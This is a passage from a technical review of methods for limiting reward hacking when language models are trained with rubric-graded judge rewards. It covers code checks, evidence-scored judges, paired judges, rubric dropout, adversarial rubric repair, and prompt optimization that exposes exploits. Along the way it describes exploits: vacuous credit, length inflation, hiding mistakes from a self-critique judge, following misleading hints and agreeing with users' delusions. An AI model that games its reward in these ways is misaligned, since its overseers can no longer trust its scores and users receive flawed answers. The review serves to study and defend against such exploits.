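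The training results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of code. Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on three datasets and averaged its scores over 15 benchmarks. The average was 73.5 before training, 76.4 to 77.4 after training on final answers alone, and 77.7 to 78.2 with the new rewards. Simple rules can grade most of these benchmarks, so the gains probably don't come from pleasing a judge. However, the answer-only baseline had no rubric, so the gains could come from the rubrics rather than from checking criteria with code. The researchers also used the same 15 benchmarks to choose each run's best checkpoint and measured false positives only on fixed responses.

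### What exact checks cost

Exact checks can reject valid answers as well as evasive ones. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a question asks which component of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam, and the target is "Boiler". A deliberately evasive response mentioned only "the main heat exchange vessel". The judge gave it full credit, while the extractor found no answer and the code gave it zero. Comparing text with "Boiler" would also fail "steam generator", unless the rubric listed it as an alternative. The rubric writers had to confirm that the reference answer passes every essential criterion, but this doesn't ensure that other valid answers pass. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of those fail. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics datasets, 5% to 12% of valid answers failed.

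Wrongly rejecting some answers may be acceptable in training. Egashira and colleagues' policies stopped using the formatting that their checker wrongly rejected, and a policy could likewise learn to write "boiler". A check that measured the wrong thing would be worse. For example, a rule for c2 that searches for "4 g" would always credit "you can safely take more than 4 g". Egashira and colleagues found that a false positive did far more damage when its trigger always worked than when it worked half the time, so a mistake that a rule makes every time can be the most exploitable kind.

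Yu and colleagues describe a milder case. Their text check measures similarity, and it can give a score above 0.9 to both a transcription with one mistake and one with ten. They stretch the scores within each group to separate such responses, but the check still compares characters rather than meaning, so leaving "not" out of a long warning would barely lower the score.

A developer can read a rule written in code, see a mistake in it and predict which responses the mistake will affect. Moving a criterion into code therefore makes the comparison analyzable again, but not the extraction before it. This works only for criteria that have a definite value to extract.

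*Judging the Judges* reports that 42.9% of the policy's responses reached a cap of 4,000 characters after training with GPT-4o mini as judge. Adding a length penalty cut this to 0.2% and raised the HealthBench score from 0.296 to 0.314 on 1,000 prompts. Part of the gain may have come from the test cutting responses off at 1,024 tokens, which made shorter answers more likely to be complete.

### Requiring evidence for credit

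When a criterion must stay with a judge, one can ask the judge for more than a verdict. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) does this to prevent vacuous credit, its term for credit given when the required information or action is completely absent. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge credits it with asking.

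To measure the problem, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied the criterion while keeping the generic statements. For comparison, GPT-5.5 also made versions that kept the required content but not the generic statements. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
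|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If these rates applied to c2, a judge would usually still credit an answer with both the safer alternative and its dose limit deleted. The rates are accurate only if GPT-5.5 removed all the relevant content, and any traces it left would make the judges look worse than they are.

MetaRubric's judge gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1. Satisfaction measures whether the response meets the requirement, coverage whether it contains the required content, and support whether the evidence backs it up. The criterion earns the lowest of the three:

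credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

An answer that confidently mentions dosage without giving a dose might score 0.9 for satisfaction and 0 for coverage, so its reward would be zero. An answer with the wrong dose would score high on coverage but fail on satisfaction.

A second check uses a small model that reads only the response and answers multiple-choice questions about the facts the response should contain. Fan and Yoon removed training questions that the small model could answer without the response. They also revised the rubric during training, accepting a revision only if it improved agreement with reference judgments on held-out responses and passed a separate review. These conditions are much like the gates that Asgari and colleagues tested.

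Fan and Yoon's main result is a gain of 6 to 20 percentage points on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with an answer key, compared with GRPO and an ordinary judge. But they also tried three other training algorithms, which accounted for most of the gain.

| Test | Policy | GRPO | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| PubMedQA | Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
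| PubMedQA | Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| HealthBench-Hard | Qwen3-4B | 10.6% | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| HealthBench-Hard | Qwen3-8B | 7.2% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| HealthBench-Hard | Gemma-e2b | 13.1% | 14.9% | 15.7% |

In five of the six rows, the best other algorithm was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. MetaRubric's results ranged from 0.3 points below the best other algorithm to 1.8 points above it. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

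Removing the evidence checks from the full method lowered the Qwen3-4B score on HealthBench-Hard by 1.2 points and a related model's score on a dental imaging test by 2.6. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered the same scores by 3.2 and 4.4 points. The evidence checks seem to help, but less than adapting the rubric. The deletion test used the ordinary grading prompt, so it doesn't measure how much vacuous credit the three scores would prevent.

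Taking the minimum guarantees that a criterion's credit can't exceed its coverage score. But the same judge supplies all three scores, and a phrase that distorts the satisfaction score may distort the coverage score too. Adapting the rubric also makes the reward harder to analyze. When Fan and Yoon trained a new policy on the final rubric alone, it scored 9.0% on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0% for the full method and 10.6% for GRPO with the original rubric. A developer who read only the final rubric would therefore learn little about why the full method produced a better policy.

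### Combining two judges

Comparing two judges can reveal mistakes if the judges make different ones. *Judging the Judges* combines two judges' ratings and gives more weight to the more confident judge. It uses the probabilities each judge assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5 to calculate an average rating and a variance, then weights the average by 1/(1 + variance). If one judge is certain of a 4, its variance is 0 and its weight is 1. If the other is split evenly between 2 and 4, its average is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5, or about 3.7.

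When the judges differ by more than a threshold, the method replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. This makes the response's advantage zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. For the medical prompts, the threshold was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on the English part of HealthBench, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. GPT-4o mini had also supplied training rewards, so they regraded the same responses with GLM-5.3-Flash.

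| Source of the training reward | Score from GPT-4o mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.9% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% | 33.2% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, with filter | 34.7% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted, with filter | 36.4% | 35.5% |

Without the filter, the two pairs scored 30.7% and 33.0% with GPT-4o mini as grader, each lower than the better of its two judges scored alone. With the filter, both pairs scored higher than every single judge, but the Gemini pair lost its advantage over DeepSeek when GLM was the grader. The weighted pair stayed ahead with both graders.

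In additional runs that paired GPT-4o mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter removed about a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those. The filter therefore mainly removed responses that GPT-4o mini had rated leniently. In one case, the rubric required the response to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the response said overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

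The result is sensitive to the threshold. On half of the HealthBench prompts, the score was 33.1% without a filter, 23.5% with a threshold of 25%, 36.5% with 30%, and 33.7% with 35%. This variation suggests that the method is fragile or that single runs vary a lot. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers averaged five runs, the best combination scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

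Judging 6,400 responses with the two models cost $4.46. Using GPT-4o alone cost $18.42 and produced a worse policy. Waiting time per batch doubled to about two seconds because the software called the judges one after the other.

These runs lasted only 100 steps, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments the reference score kept rising until about step 200. The trial therefore shows that two judges can give a better reward early in training, but not whether they withstand longer optimization. The filter also misses flaws that both judges share. When only one judge detects a dangerous error, the filter drops the response, so the policy isn't penalized for the error.

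Using two judges makes the reward harder to exploit but doesn't restore the ability to analyze it. The judges return only overall ratings, so developers can't tell which criterion caused a disagreement. Disagreements still help developers choose which responses to read, since nobody can read them all.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues made the rules less predictable and left the judge unchanged. Rubric Dropout randomly drops 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, but always keeps at least three. Within a step, the same criteria apply to every response to a prompt, so the rewards remain comparable. The judge already returns verdicts on all criteria in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

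On average, dropout leaves the incentives unchanged. If it removes each criterion with probability f, a response's expected advantage, before division by the standard deviation, is 1 − f times its usual value. What dropout adds is noise, with variance

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

where δₖ is the difference between the response's verdict on criterion k and the group's average verdict. The noise is greatest for a response whose advantage depends on one heavy criterion.

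In the group of four equally good warfarin answers, the one that the judge wrongly credits with c2 has an advantage of +1.73 whenever c2 counts. When c2 doesn't count, all four tie and the policy learns nothing from them. If c2 counted half the time, training would reinforce the mistake half as often, but it would also reinforce a correct dose limit half as often if that were the only difference between the answers. Dropout favors answers that are better on many criteria, because they still tend to score higher when some criteria are missing. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

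The table shows the average scores that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600. GPT-4o mini supplied the training rewards.

| Policy | Test | No dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
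| Qwen3-1.7B | Medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Eleven of the twelve dropout runs beat the run without dropout, and the other tied. With 50% dropout, the share of criteria that GPT-4o mini credited but Claude rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5% for the 8-billion-parameter policy in science.

The individual gains are less certain. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, which is about the same as without dropout. This 3.1-point difference between identical set-ups is larger than most of the gains in the table, but not the largest ones in science.

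Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. The medical policy without dropout peaked at 31.2%, above the late average of any dropout run. Stopping training at that peak would have worked better than dropout, but finding the peak requires a reference judge, and Claude costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini.

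Dropout is less effective when criteria repeat each other. If two criteria state the same requirement and each is dropped half the time, both are dropped together only a quarter of the time, so the exploit is still rewarded on three steps out of four. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across six comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain came from the medical policy with repeated runs, and in the earlier pair of runs Block Dropout did 1.1 points worse than ordinary dropout.

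The full rubric stays readable, but it no longer describes the reward at any one step. When c4 is missing, recommending ibuprofen without a warning doesn't lower the reward in that step. Yang and colleagues suggest never dropping criteria that must always apply, but didn't test this. Dropout gives a developer no new information about what the judge will credit, so it only slows exploitation.

### Attacking the rubric before training

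The warfarin rubric has no criterion against telling the patient to stop taking the drug. MetaRubric might still penalize that advice, because its judge also scores how well the evidence supports the whole response, and that score caps the rubric reward. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps before training starts. One language model plays every role except the judge that applies the rubric. As attacker, it writes a response meant to satisfy the whole rubric but contain a serious defect. If the judge gives the response full marks, the model acts as quality judge and checks whether the defect is real and serious. If it is, the model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the response then loses credit and the model, as reviewer, approves the new wording. The process ends after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

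In one example, a rubric for a question about France checks only that the response names Paris as the capital. An adversarial response that places Paris in Asia still gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks for that error.

The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to choose the better of two responses in nine test sets. Accuracy was 70.1% with rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question, 74.0% with rubrics from Zhang and colleagues' refinement method, and 77.1% with the repaired rubrics. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, which fits Asgari and colleagues' finding that self-review alone can damage a rubric. It was 72.8% when the attacker wrote responses that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate defects.

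The repairs added few criteria to the rubrics. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, because most repairs made existing criteria more precise. Refining criteria in this way avoids much of the dilution that comes from adding a new penalty for every exploit.

Testing whether a rubric picks the better of two responses can miss that it has become too strict, because if a repair adds an unnecessary requirement that both responses fail, their ranking doesn't change. Because the same model attacks, confirms defects, repairs and reviews, a mistaken idea of what makes a good answer could pass through every stage. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the rubric.

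They also trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. Repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, Qwen2.5-3B's length-controlled win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the next best method. Qwen3-4B's rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2%. The researchers call the gains indirect evidence of less reward hacking because they remain after controlling for length and style.

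This method improves analyzability more than the others that keep a judge. It produces a fixed rubric that a person can read, and each repair comes with an example of the answer that made it necessary. Each rubric requires several rounds of model calls, but only once. A failed attack is weak evidence that a rubric is sound, because the attacker may have missed a defect that will emerge in training. An attack can also succeed because the judge misapplies a good criterion. Clearer wording may prevent that particular mistake, but it does not make the judge less opaque.

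### Reading exploits in an optimized prompt

What a policy learns in training is hidden in billions of weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, optimize the model's instructions instead of its weights. They use the optimizer GEPA, which gives a strong language model a batch of responses with their rewards, has it improve the instructions, and keeps revisions that raise the reward. If the best strategy is to exploit the reward, the instructions may describe that strategy in plain words.

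They tested three tasks with known exploits:

- Multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward favored following the hint.
- Conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. The reward favored agreeing with users who trusted AI and correcting the others.
- Word puzzles in which the model had to criticize its own solution. The judge read the criticism too, so the model could score higher by hiding its mistakes.

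The puzzle is the closest to a rubric reward, since its exploit resembles the self-praise that developers have reported.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reinforcement learning. They used GPT-5 to check whether the optimized instructions or the trained model's written reasoning revealed the exploit. Among models that exploited the reward often, the instructions revealed the exploit more consistently than the written reasoning did. GPT-5's labels agreed with those of two people 88% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 93% of the time.

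Biddulph and Carroll tested under conditions that favored prompts. They chose exploits that need no written reasoning, so the trained model could use them without mentioning them. In most runs, they also told the optimizer to look for exploits, although prompts seemed easier to monitor even without that instruction.

A developer can also edit the prompt. When another model deleted the passages about the exploit, exploitation and the reward that GEPA had optimized both fell, while the true reward rose. The editing model had been told which exploit to remove, so the test shows that deletion works once someone has identified the exploit.

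Prompt optimization can also serve as a test before ordinary training, which needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. But an optimizer that reasons in words will probably miss exploits that nobody would think of writing down, such as the gibberish answers in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so finding no exploit in the prompt is weak evidence that the reward is safe.

Unlike the others, this method restores some ability to analyze the reward, because a person can read the strategy learned from it. The judge itself remains unreadable, so the method can show that hiding mistakes raises the reward but not why the judge scores it higher.

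### When related judges train and test

Several of these trials used models from one company both to supply rewards and to measure the results.

| Method | Source of training reward | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Rubric Rewards | Purpose-trained model and code | Mostly answer matching, GPT-4o mini for open answers |
| Two judges with filter | GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o mini, then GLM-5.3-Flash; answer key for science |
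| MetaRubric | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5; answer key for PubMedQA |
| Rubric Dropout | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| RubricArmor | GPT-4.1-mini by default | GPT-4.1 |
| Prompt optimization | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, partly checked by people; answer key for hinted questions |

*Judging the Judges* graded its policies a second time with GLM-5.3-Flash instead of GPT-4o mini. The policies trained with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o as judges lost 3.1 and 5.1 points, while those trained with DeepSeek, Gemini or Qwen as the only judge lost between 0.7 and 2.0. GPT-4o mini thus seems to favor policies trained with judges from its own family, by an amount similar to MetaRubric's gains of 2.5 to 3.2 points over GRPO on HealthBench-Hard. Much of this advantage should cancel out when comparing two policies trained with the same judge, unless one method makes its policy better at matching that family's preferences.

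Of the methods that keep a judge, Rubric Dropout had the most demanding test. A model from another company graded the policy every 20 steps, for at least 600 steps in most runs. The trial also showed most clearly that quality still fell under the countermeasure. A comparison of final scores, or a run of 100 steps, could easily miss such a decline.
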